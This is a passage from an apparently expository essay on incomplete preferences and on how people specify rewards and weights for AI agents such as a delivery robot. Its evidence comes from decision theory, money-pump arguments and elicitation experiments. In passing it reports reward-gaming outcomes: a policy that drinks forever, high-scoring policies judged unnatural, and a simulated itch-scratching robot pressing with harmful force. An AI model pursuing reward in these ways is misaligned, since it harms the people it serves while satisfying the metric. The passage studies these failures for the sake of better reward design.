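The test is weaker at telling a gap from a hidden preference, because a user who doesn't know their own weights may state no preference both times. Wang uses Sartre's example of a student who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even if the student could foresee exactly what each choice would achieve, the choice would intuitively still be hard. Wang reports that most philosophers who work on such cases agree, while a minority, the epistemicists, hold that the difficulty always comes from ignorance. The student may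 still be ignorant of his own priorities, so the example need not persuade an epistemicist.

When the improvement to C is small, noisy answers make it hard to distinguish a user who was indifferent between B and the original C from one who cannot rank them. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 10, the indifferent user picks the improved C only 55% of the time. A user who cannot rank them and chooses at random picks it 50% of the time, and telling these rates apart reliably takes nearly 800 answers. If C instead gains 0.20 on every feature, about a dozen answers are enough, because the indifferent user picks it 88% of the time while the other user still chooses at random.

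### From axioms to a set of weights

The standard argument for a single utility function is the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which assumes completeness, meaning that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought this assumption "very dubious", as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) point out in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Aumann (1962) developed the first systematic theory without it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He considered all the axioms unrealistic as descriptions of people, but completeness was the one he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Bewley's 1986 work on incomplete beliefs is perhaps the earliest to represent incomplete preferences explicitly by a set of functions that all have to agree.

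Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved the best-known version for tastes, the expected multi-utility theorem, in 2004. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, sets out their result and extends it. Let p, q, r and s be lotteries, meaning lists of probabilities over a finite set of outcomes, and write p ≿ q for "p is at least as good as q". The theorem has three axioms:

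- Preorder: p ≿ p, and if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- Independence: p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r, for every r and every α strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: the values of α in [0, 1] for which αp + (1 − α)q ≿ αr + (1 − α)s form a closed set, so a comparison that holds all the way up to a limit also holds at the limit.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

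p ≿ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

where E_p[u] is the average of u under p. The set is unique apart from changes that affect no comparison, such as rescaling a function or adding mixtures of functions already in U.

Independence is the most demanding of the three. McCarthy and colleagues remark that few people's tastes satisfy it for drinks that mix coffee, milk and sugar in different proportions. It is more plausible for lotteries, since the person receives only one of the possible outcomes rather than a mixture of them.

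The proof is geometric. Independence implies that whether p ≿ q depends only on the direction of the difference p − q. If a person approves of two differences, transitivity and independence imply that they also approve of the sum. The approved differences therefore form a convex cone, and continuity makes the cone closed. Every closed convex cone is the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it, and each half-space corresponds to one utility function.

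For linear rewards, replace the lotteries with lists of average feature totals, μ. Tossing a coin between two policies mixes their lists in the same way that it mixes lotteries, and McCarthy and colleagues prove the result for spaces of this kind when the number of dimensions is finite or countable. The only functions that respect the mixing are w·μ plus a constant, and the constant cancels in comparisons. So there is a set W of weight vectors such that

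μ ≿ μ′ exactly when w·(μ − μ′) ≥ 0 for every w in W

If several weight vectors satisfy this inequality, so does any mixture of them. Adding all the mixtures to W therefore changes no comparison, so we can always take W to be convex. If improving a feature never makes things worse, the weights cannot be negative, and we can scale them to sum to 1. W is then a region like the robot's triangle, although it may have curved edges if no finite list of statements describes it. Adding completeness as a fourth axiom shrinks the region to a point. Nau shows in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that a convex set also appears when a person's probabilities are incomplete along with their utilities.

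The formula for W is the same as the dominance test. People can draw the same triangle and rule out route A for the same reason whether they believe the user has exact weights or no exact weights. The theorem shows that incomplete preferences can be orderly enough to serve as an objective, but it is no evidence that any particular user has such preferences.

### What a single reward gets wrong

People who label training data for language models usually have to pick one of two answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this makes a rational person look erratic. Someone who has to choose between options they cannot compare may choose at random and reverse the choice when the same pair comes up again. A system that assumes complete preferences will treat the reversal as a mistake, which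 also affects how much reason it has to defer to that person.

In the robot example, let B⁻ be route B with 0.02 taken off every score. A labeller always picks B over B⁻ but tosses a coin between B and C, and between C and B⁻. The coin tosses would imply that B equals C and C equals B⁻, and therefore that B equals B⁻, so no single reward fits all three comparisons. If a designer still fits a Bradley–Terry model, with one reward per route and the same number of answers for each pair, the best fit predicts the following choices.

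| Comparison | Labeller | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 50% | 68% |
| C over B⁻ | 50% | 68% |
| B over B⁻ | 100% | 82% |

The fitted reward adds a preference for B over C that the labeller does not have and weakens the only preference they do have. More answers of the same kind will not help, because the labeller needs a way to say that the two options cannot be compared.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, worry about what a system might do with such invented preferences. Their example is a person choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may not have a preference yet, but a system with a complete ranking could still reliably steer them towards whichever option it scores higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments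 in which people's preferences were incomplete.

They concede, however, that within a single narrow task, people are typically willing to trade their values off against each other, and a single utility function can then represent what people want. Delivery routes are probably such a task. Their argument is much stronger for a general-purpose assistant that helps people choose careers.

Designers who want to avoid a single reward often compute a Pareto front, the list of options that no other option beats on every objective. Wang argues that this doesn't identify hard choices either. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on a Pareto front, since each is better in one respect, but nobody would find the choice hard. Two baskets of fruit on the front might be equally good or incomparable, and the front doesn't show which.

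A set of weights does better on this point. If all the weights in W give two options the same value, the options are equally good. If they all rank the same option higher, that option is better. If their rankings differ, there is a gap. This only works if W is accurate. If the designer hasn't asked the user enough questions, the rankings may differ only because the designer doesn't know the user's preferences, and the robot would report a hard choice where the user has an easy answer.

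Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reaches the fourth view through ethics. Philosophers have shown that some sets of plausible principles for ranking populations cannot all hold. Together, the principles require outcome 1 to be at least as good as outcome 2, outcome 2 at least as good as outcome 3, and so on in a circle back to outcome 1, which no consistent ranking allows. Eckersley proposes leaving some of these comparisons open and proves that at least two must be left open. If only one were, the others would form a chain between its two outcomes, and transitivity would settle it.

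One could also break the circle by rejecting a principle. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about which principle to give up. But this argument rests on disagreement, so someone who believes that a correct trade-off exists could accept it too.

Eckersley thinks the largest difficulty is deciding how a system should act when its objective doesn't rank the options. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or treat the options as equal, but none of these is ideal. Wang notes that the stakes matter. A coin toss is a good way to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but it seems wrong for Sartre's student. People can often settle such a choice by deliberating until they form a preference, but Wang doubts that current AI agents can.

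### The money pump

A robot that may choose freely across a gap seems open to exploitation. Suppose it is about to take B and someone offers it C instead. C is not worse, so the robot may swap. It is then offered B⁻, and because there is also a gap between C and B⁻, it may swap again. After both swaps it has B⁻, which is worse than B by 0.02 under every admissible weight vector.

If the trader makes only B worse, the robot can lose up to 0.28. After fifteen reductions, C is at least as good as B under all the weights and better under most of them, so the robot refuses. But if the trader makes both routes slightly worse in turn, C never gains this advantage over B, and the robot's losses have no limit.

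This is a money pump, a series of trades that a person accepts one by one, ending up with less than they started with. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses such pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness. A robot with exact weights is safe, because it either prefers B to C and declines the first swap, or prefers C to B⁻ and declines the second. A minimax regret robot is also safe here, since it keeps B.

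As Thornley points out, the pump doesn't force the robot to make either swap. The robot could have refused either one without acting against its preferences. The problem is that its preferences don't require it to refuse.

### Will such a robot complete its own preferences?

Refusing every swap across a gap would stop this pump, but Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that it can also block a series of trades whose end result everyone prefers. They model a system with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have exact preferences and a veto. In their example, two people sharing a pizza both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about where anchovy ranks. One vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and the other vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't use those two trades to get from mushroom to pepperoni.

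The robot's committee has one member for each corner of the triangle. Suppose the robot starts with B⁻ and is offered C in 40 of 100 deliveries, and starts with C and is offered B in the other 60. The committee vetoes every swap. Before the first delivery, however, its members could sign a contract to always swap B⁻ for C, and to swap C for B with probability two thirds.

| Route taken | With vetoes | With the contract, on average |
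|---|---|---|
| B⁻ | 40 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 60 |
| B | 0 | 40 |

The contract replaces every B⁻ with B and leaves the number of Cs unchanged, so all the members gain. If they make the random draw once, when they sign, the robot ranks the three routes completely from then on. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind has an incentive to fill them. They acknowledge that, oddly, the members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest that a designer or a training process could supply the foresight instead.

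In the discussion below the post, Thornley replied that the argument depends on this short-sighted veto rule. Under Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, the agent avoids any sequence of trades if another available sequence ends at least as well on all its utility functions and better on at least one. A robot that starts with B⁻ and knows it can trade for C and then for B will therefore accept C, then choose freely between C and B. The contract has nothing left to improve. A robot that cannot see the later offer never finds out what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

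Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered. Thornley responded by treating the uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose accepting C gives the robot a 50% chance of a later offer of B, which it would take. Accepting C then amounts to an even chance of B or C. That lottery is better than B⁻ by 0.05 and 0.07 at two corners of the triangle and worse by 0.13 at (0, 1, 0), so the robot may accept or refuse C without making a clear mistake.

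Thornley grants that a far-sighted designer might have reason to complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but only if the designer expects some series of offers more than others. Suppose the agent chooses between B and C, and it is equally likely that picking B would lead to an offer of an improved C or that picking C would lead to an offer of an improved B. Whichever option it picks, there is a 50% chance that the other choice would have led to an improved version of that option, so completing its preferences in advance doesn't help. Some designers also want gaps in a system's preferences because they hope the gaps will make the system easier to shut down.

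### The price of remembering

For the original pump, Thornley proposes that the robot never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The robot gave up B to get C, so when someone offers B⁻, which is worse than B under every admissible weight vector, it refuses and keeps C. This policy never requires the robot to act against its preferences, because C was not worse than B. Thornley extends the policy to longer series of choices, assuming that strict preferences are transitive and that the agent knows all the offers in advance and can work out what it will do later.

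The drawback is that the robot's choices depend on its past. Suppose two robots have the same triangle of weights, and both are offered B⁻ when they are about to take C. The one that gave up B has to refuse, while the one that started with C may accept. The routes and the user's preferences don't explain the difference. In an MDP, a policy chooses actions from the current state alone, so the designer would have to add a record of rejected options to the state, which could make planning much harder.

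The policy can also fail when the robot's options change unexpectedly. If the robot has swapped B for C and a flood then closes C, B⁻ may be the only route left, but the policy forbids it. Thornley's guarantee applies only when the robot knows its options in advance, so a designer would have to write an exception for this case.

The main disagreement is over whether this dependence on the past is a defect. Gustafsson's case for completeness relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. This principle implies that the two robots should treat B⁻ alike. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead take the success of history-dependent policies as a reason to doubt the principle. People do remember what they gave up. Someone who turned down a job for a better location, for example, may reasonably refuse a worse version of that job later,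 even if they would have considered it had they never received the first offer.

Another worry is that a robot that keeps honouring its past choices will end up acting as if it had exact weights. Petersen (2023) calls this trammelling in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen proves that a rule similar to Thornley's keeps agents with incomplete preferences from ending up with a worse plan than they could have had, even under uncertainty. If no new options appear, the rule closes none of the gaps in the agent's preferences. If options appear that the agent had never considered, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much of its preferences the agent can effectively complete.

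Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could have gone to the water instead. The same is true of a robot that plans ahead. If it can randomise, any plan that no other plan dominates is also the best plan under some admissible weight vector, so an observer watching it carry out the plan could always find exact weights that fit. The robot's lack of exact weights would show up only across many robots. Given the same triangle and the same offers, some would take B and others C, and either choice would be acceptable to the user.

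## Whether people can give reliable numerical weights

A designer who asks a robot's user for exact weights will usually get them, even if the user had none in mind, because people readily answer questions about importance. But the user might have given different numbers if asked differently. If so, it matters whether looser statements about the weights are any more stable.

### One person, five methods

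In their 1997 internet experiment, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had 407 people, most of them students, compare jobs. Each person thought of three jobs relevant to their own situation, picked two to five features such as salary or career prospects, and scored the jobs on each. They then weighted the features by five methods in random order. Four were direct rating, SMART, swing weighting and trade-off questions. The fifth was the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), in which a person says, for every pair of features, how much more important one is than the other, using phrases that stand for numbers.

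The scores stayed the same throughout, so only the weights could change the result. All five methods put the same job first for 69% of the participants. For the other 31%, the top job depended on which method was used, even with only three jobs to choose from. The full ranking was the same under all five methods for 56% of the participants.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen think that each method steers people towards a few numbers. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, and in SMART 44% did. Hardly anyone went outside the range from 10 to 100. People tend to move in fairly even steps from the method's starting number, up from 10 in SMART and down from 100 in swing weighting. In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), Pöyhönen gives the example of someone who rates four features 10, 20, 40 and 70 in SMART but 70, 80, 90 and 100 in swing weighting. The top feature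 then counts seven times as much as the bottom one in SMART, but about 1.4 times as much in swing weighting.

A robot user with the same habit might give these answers.

| Method | Safety, speed, quietness | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 40, 20, 10 points | 0.743 | 0.700 |
| Swing weighting | 100, 90, 80 points | 0.648 | 0.674 |

The features rank in the same order in both rows, but the robot takes B after the first interview and C after the second. The swing weights also contradict the user's statement that speed counts at least twice as much as quietness.

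The AHP answers also suggest this. For some participants "strongly more important" stood for a ratio of 5, and for others it stood for 2.33. Both groups chose the phrase about equally often (22% and 18% of the time), and the average ratio between their top two features fell from nearly 4 in the first group to a little over 2 in the second. If people had definite ratios in mind, the second group should have picked stronger phrases, because each phrase stood for a smaller number. Pöyhönen concludes that the numbers people give mostly express a ranking.

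Participants also contradicted themselves. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked a trade-off question about every pair of features, which is more than the method needs, and measured the conflict between the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The conflict averaged 0.15 with three features, 0.22 with four and 0.29 with five. Only 36 of 373 people were perfectly consistent, and all of them had said that every feature was equally important. Another 35 gave answers that left some feature with no weight. For example, they judged a job with the best salary and the worst prospects to be no better than one with the worst of both. Participants worked alone, with no feedback on their consistency, and an analyst would probably have caught the worst contradictions.

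### Ranges, splits and starting points

When a feature's range doubles, its weight should double too. In the earlier swing weighting interview, the user gave 60 points to saving 20 minutes and 100 to safety, which makes the full improvement in safety worth about 33 minutes. The table shows how that trade-off changes if the designer widens the range of delivery times to 40 minutes.

| Range of delivery times | Points for speed | Full safety improvement is worth |
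|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 60 | 33 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 60 (no adjustment) | 67 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 90 (half the adjustment) | 44 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 120 (full adjustment) | 33 minutes |

Experiments suggest that people fall somewhere in the middle rows. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights too little with both methods they tested. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range, and that swing weights and trade-off answers responded, but less than they should have. Merely displaying the range may not help much. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen showed it to only some of their AHP participants, and the weights did not differ between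 the two groups, although everyone had already seen the ranges elsewhere in the experiment.

Weights also change when an analyst splits a feature into parts. In several early experiments, the parts together got more weight than the whole feature had. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* suggests that this happens because people first divide the weight equally among the features in front of them, then adjust too little. This explanation fitted the weights given by employees of an electric utility, who judged the same features once in a single list and once in groups. Pöyhönen cautions that the early experiments relied on group averages. In her own data, splitting a feature raised its weight for some people and lowered it for others.

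The problem remains when people give only a ranking, if a formula then turns the ranking into weights. With three features, the rank-order centroid formula gives quietness, ranked last, a weight of 0.111. If the designer splits quietness into quietness by day and quietness by night, and these rank third and fourth of four features, their weights total 0.208. The weight on quietness has nearly doubled even though the user's opinions have not changed.

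If people start from equal weights, their final weights should be too close together. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan looked for this tendency in 146 students choosing a means of transport (*Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, 2021). It was weaker in AHP and the best-worst method than in SMART, swing weighting and dividing up points. In the best-worst method, people compare every feature with both the most and the least important one. Arranging the features in groups reduced the tendency in all five methods. The same researchers later found that SMART, which starts from a low number, produced higher weights for the most important features and lower weights for the least important ones than swing weighting did (*Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, 2022). The best-worst method spread the weights further than either.

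Nobody knows the students' true weights, so a wider spread is not necessarily more accurate. The internet experiment showed that AHP's usual scale itself inflates ratios, so AHP may appear to resist the bias toward equal weights partly because its scale adds a bias in the opposite direction.

### Do people know their own weights?

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence that people can give reliable numerical weights. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine features, then reported how much weight they thought they had put on each feature. For a typical person, the reported weights correlated with the weights that best explained their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of someone's choices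 were less accurate about that person's weights, so participants probably had some direct knowledge of how they had chosen.

About half the people choosing homes used only a single feature, which is easy to report. The correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 after excluding these people.

But two sets of weights can be highly correlated and still differ greatly. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen give the example of (0.03, 0.27, 0.70) and (0.31, 0.33, 0.36), which are almost perfectly correlated. If these are the weights on quietness, speed and safety, the robot takes B under the first set and C under the second. Morris and colleagues also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights, which was between 0.12 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. If we rescale the robot's swing weights so that safety is 1, the weight on speed is 0.6, and C overtakes B when it reaches 0.64. From weights reported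 this accurately, a designer could learn which features matter, but not whether the robot should take B or C.

Parents choosing schools did less well at stating their weights. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), 16% of their choices would have been different if they had followed their stated weights instead of the weights their choices revealed. Their ratings of each feature's importance had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the revealed weights. This correlation was calculated across parents for each feature, so it is not directly comparable with the figures for homes and films.

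### Rewards for a series of actions

Regan and Boutilier give three reasons why rewards for MDPs are even harder to specify. People find it hard to put exact numbers on the strength of their preferences. They may have to do so for every state and action, although building the reward from a few features makes this easier. They may also confuse the immediate reward of a state with its long-run value. For example, a designer might reward the robot for reaching a pedestrian crossing because the crossing leads to a safe footpath. If the robot collects this reward at every time step it spends there, it may earn the most by staying at the crossing instead of continuing to the footpath.

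In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to choose rewards for an agent on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its score is the number of time steps on which it is not hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four numerical rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

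Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted rewards that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts of the grid. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though they look like a reasonable judgment of how pleasant each condition is. Most participants (83%) reasoned about how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

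Practitioners usually deal with such problems by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward that way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports researchers' own accounts of how they designed the rewards for eight publications. In all eight cases, they adjusted a linear reward by hand until the learned driving was satisfactory.

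Weights that someone has tuned by trial and error are poor evidence of what they want, because the weights may fit the learning algorithm better than the task. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.07). They also studied human designers. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they kept under at least one standard algorithm.

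Feedback can help people choose weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights in a simulated moon landing to match the preferences of an expert, who had compared pairs of video clips. All of them could see how their weights scored each clip, and six also got a single number for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices. Those six landed on the target 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five, and reported a workload 30% lower. They still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. In an earlier study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), practitioners chose between finished reward functions, and the same kind of score again made the task easier and the choices better. Both samples were tiny, but the studies suggest that comparisons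 are useful for checking numerical weights even when they do not replace them.

Language models can now tune a reward by writing it as code, training a policy, reading the results and revising. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods and found diminishing returns from extra rounds, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. Someone still has to judge the behaviour. On a set of tasks for humanoid robots, nine learned policies earned over 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two human raters found all nine unnatural. In another simulation, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

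### Whether constraints are any easier

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that imprecise statements may help, and if people's numbers mostly express rankings, it seems natural to ask only for the ranking. But some constraints contain numbers too, and an interval contains two. Suppose the user gives safety 100 points, speed "50 to 70" and quietness "10 to 30". The user doesn't have to decide between 60 and 65, but all four limits are round numbers of the kind people usually choose, and the starting number may have influenced all of them. The intervals also leave both B and C possible.

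"At least twice as much" also contains a number. If people use "strongly more important" equally often for 5 and for 2.33, a designer should not trust their "twice" much. If the user's second statement in the robot example means only that speed counts at least as much as quietness, the admissible set grows, but in this case B and C still dominate A, and B's maximum regret is still 0.10.

Even a plain ranking of weights depends on the range each objective covers. A user who values the full safety improvement at 33 minutes can correctly say that safety counts at least as much as speed if delivery times span 20 minutes, but not if they span 40. If the user repeats the statement out of habit when the span is 40, the resulting constraint rules out their own weights. The person who chose the wrong rewards for thirst and hunger would have made a similar mistake even without giving numbers, because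 they explained that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry. As a constraint, that statement excludes every reward that encodes the task. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that their yes-or-no questions about rewards do not address the confusion between immediate and long-run value.

People can compare whole outcomes without giving weights, and two tests have looked directly at how they find it. Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, had 459 Dutch adults with diabetes assess glucose monitors with seven features, both by making 12 choices between devices and by swing weighting. Participants rated the choices easier to answer, at 4.60 out of 6 against 3.88 for swing weighting. During the swing weighting 165 people dropped out, compared with 101 during the choices. The swing-weighting rating covered both ranking the features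 and giving them points, so the numbers may not have been the hard part.

Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues repeated the comparison with 307 lung cancer patients, five features and instructional videos in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* (2024). Over 65% found both tasks easy, but the two methods agreed only moderately on how each patient ranked the features. In *Does technique matter* (2014), a pilot study of five weighting techniques, 74% of respondents preferred comparing features in pairs to rating each on a five-point scale. But 69% also preferred ranking the features and dividing up points to using the rating scale, so people may not dislike numbers as such.

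The diabetes study also found that the weights implied by people's choices varied far more than the swing weights. The most important feature counted 14.9 times as much as the least important in the choices, but only 1.4 times as much in the average swing weights. Whichello and colleagues see this even spread as characteristic of swing weighting. Averaging probably explains much of it, because people who rank the features differently cancel one another out. When the researchers computed centroid weights from each person's ranking, the group averages also differed by a factor of only about 1.5, although the formula gives each person's top feature 18 times the weight of the bottom one. Still, over 55% of participants gave equal points to at least two features, so some of the evenness was already present in individuals' weights.

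When people compare two features and also have to say how much more important one is, their answers often conflict. In *A Value-Driven Approach to the Online Consent Conundrum* (2025), which compared the values behind people's consent to the use of their data online, only 27% to 36% of the sets of answers met the usual standard of consistency. Asking only which feature matters more leaves less room for conflict, since comparisons among three features conflict only if they form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

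Close trade-offs are difficult in any format. Under the swing weights from the earlier interview, B gains 0.178 over C on safety and quietness but loses 0.167 on speed. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) links choices in which large gains and losses nearly cancel to more errors, slower answers and greater uncertainty. People may also take shortcuts. If a user looks only at safety, they will always choose B over C, and the designer will infer that speed hardly matters to them, though they may not have considered it. Half the people choosing homes used only one feature, but in the diabetes study only 19 people did so consistently.

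Few experiments seem to have directly compared exact and imprecise weights for effort, time and consistency. Regan and Boutilier say that yes-or-no questions about bounds are less demanding than requests for exact rewards, but they did not test this on people. Pöyhönen describes an experiment with groups planning traffic in Helsinki, but it compared two ways of running the discussion, both using intervals. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) cites a 2023 study that measured time and mental effort with 115 users of a blockchain network, but that study compared strategies for choosing questions against unaided selection.

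The internet experiment comes closest to showing what numerical judgments add to a ranking. Besides the five sets of weights, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen computed centroid weights from each person's ranking. The top job under these weights matched the one from direct rating, SMART, swing weighting or trade-off questions for 76% to 78% of participants, depending on the method. Any two of those four methods gave the same top job for 80% to 86%. Using the ranking alone therefore lowered agreement by only a few percentage points, and some of that gap may reflect habits in how people use numbers that affect all four methods.

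## How much precision a good decision needs

If people can rank features more reliably than they can weight them, a designer may want to stop at the ranking, depending on how much worse the decisions become. The delivery robot needed very little precision. Two loose statements ruled out route A, and one answer comparing B with C would settle the choice between them while leaving at least 37.5% of the admissible triangle intact. Results for larger problems are more mixed.

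### Optimal policies from vague rewards

Regan and Boutilier tested their method on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions each, so each problem had 50 unknown rewards. The program started with a lower and an upper bound on each reward. Each query was a yes-or-no question, "Is this reward at least b?", where b was the midpoint of the reward's current range, so either answer halved the range.

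Researchers compared two rules for choosing which reward to ask about. The simpler rule picks the reward with the widest range of possible values. The other multiplies each range by how often a policy collects that reward. It does this for both the current minimax regret policy and the adversary's competing policy, then picks the reward with the largest product. A reward that neither policy collects doesn't affect the regret between them, so the second rule doesn't pick it.

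With the second rule, maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, which proved the policy optimal. The program already had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and needed the rest for the proof. At the end, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total length. The widest-range rule cut the total length to 15.6% of the original, but regret fell more slowly. Across all 20 problems, the program using the second rule asked no questions about most of the 1,000 rewards and as many as eight about a few of them.

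The remaining set is smaller than the figure of 67.8% suggests. If all 50 ranges started out equal, halving 32 of them would leave 68% of the total length but less than a billionth of the volume. The result shows that the program could ignore most of the rewards but had to learn some quite precisely.

In the second test, the program divided three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. This problem has 90 states and ten actions, so it has 900 rewards. No person has to answer the questions, but calculating what an allocation is worth to a server takes heavy optimisation and simulation. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the rewards. When the program chose questions using the maximin policy instead, they covered 68%. The problem's structure also helped, because the program could use the fact that extra resources never make an allocation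 worth less to a server.

In both tests, a program answered the questions from a known reward function without error, but people would make some mistakes. At an error rate of 5%, the chance of answering 100 questions correctly is about 0.6%. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work. The test problems were also small. In the random MDPs, each reward was independent of the others, so many rewards concerned actions that no good policy takes. A designer who uses three feature weights can ignore less, because each weight affects the value of every route.

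### How often a ranking picks the best option

Barron and Barrett introduced a simulation for rankings, similar to the simulations of decision rules described earlier, in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*. It draws "true" weights at random, applies a formula that uses only their order, and checks whether the formula still picks the best option. They tested three formulas and called all of them "surprisingly efficacious".

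Danielson and Ekenberg (2016) object in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM* that the results depend heavily on how the program draws the true weights. It can divide 100 points at random, or score each feature at random and rescale the scores. Goodwin also drew this distinction. It matters for the robot if the user only ranks safety, speed and quietness, in which case centroid weights select B.

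| How the true weights arise | B is best | C is best | Average loss from taking B | Average loss from taking C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing 100 points | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0.012 | 0.068 |
| Scoring each feature freely, then rescaling | 45% | 55% | 0.020 | 0.030 |

In the second row, the route chosen with centroid weights, B, is wrong more often than right. Choosing B still gives the better result on average, because its average lead when it is best is 0.068, compared with 0.037 for C. Counting correct choices penalizes a wrong choice between nearly tied routes as much as a serious mistake, so it can make a ranking look worse than it is.

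Real weights need not follow either pattern. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compares rank-based weights with weights elicited from real people. Centroid weights did relatively poorly, despite their good record in simulations. The sum reciprocal formula, which adds rank-sum and rank-reciprocal points, did best. A formula that makes each weight 0.716 times the one above it did as well on three of the four measures.

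| Formula | Speed | Safety | Quietness | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum reciprocal | 0.304 | 0.522 | 0.174 | 0.717 | 0.696 |
| Fixed ratio of 0.716 | 0.321 | 0.449 | 0.230 | 0.683 | 0.686 |

These two formulas send the robot down different routes, so weights close to the real ones can still lead to a different decision. But whichever set of weights is correct, the wrong route would be only slightly worse than the right one, by 0.003 in one case and 0.022 in the other.

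*Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated users whose judgments were right on average but included random errors. Their estimates of the ratios between weights led to better decisions than rankings in some conditions, depending on the size of the errors. A designer who can get fairly careful ratio estimates therefore has some reason to ask for them instead of rankings.

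### When another question is not worth asking

Salo and Hämäläinen treat precision as something to buy. Let σ measure how far the user's statements tend to be from the truth. The analyst should choose the σ that minimises

expected loss of value(σ) + cost of elicitation(σ)

A smaller σ leads to better decisions but requires more of the user's time and effort.

Their example has two features and a continuous range of options, with one option for every pair of non-negative scores that satisfies v₁² + v₂² = 1. The user says that the first feature matters more and gives an upper bound b on the ratio of the two weights. The analyst applies maximax, which here picks the option that would be best if the ratio were exactly b. If the true ratio is r, the loss is

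[√(1 + r²) − (1 + rb)/√(1 + b²)] / (1 + r)

If the first feature is in fact worth twice as much as the second, the losses are as follows.

| User's upper bound on the ratio | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.079 |
| 6 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.0075 |
| 2.2 | 0.0005 |
| 2 (exact) | 0 |

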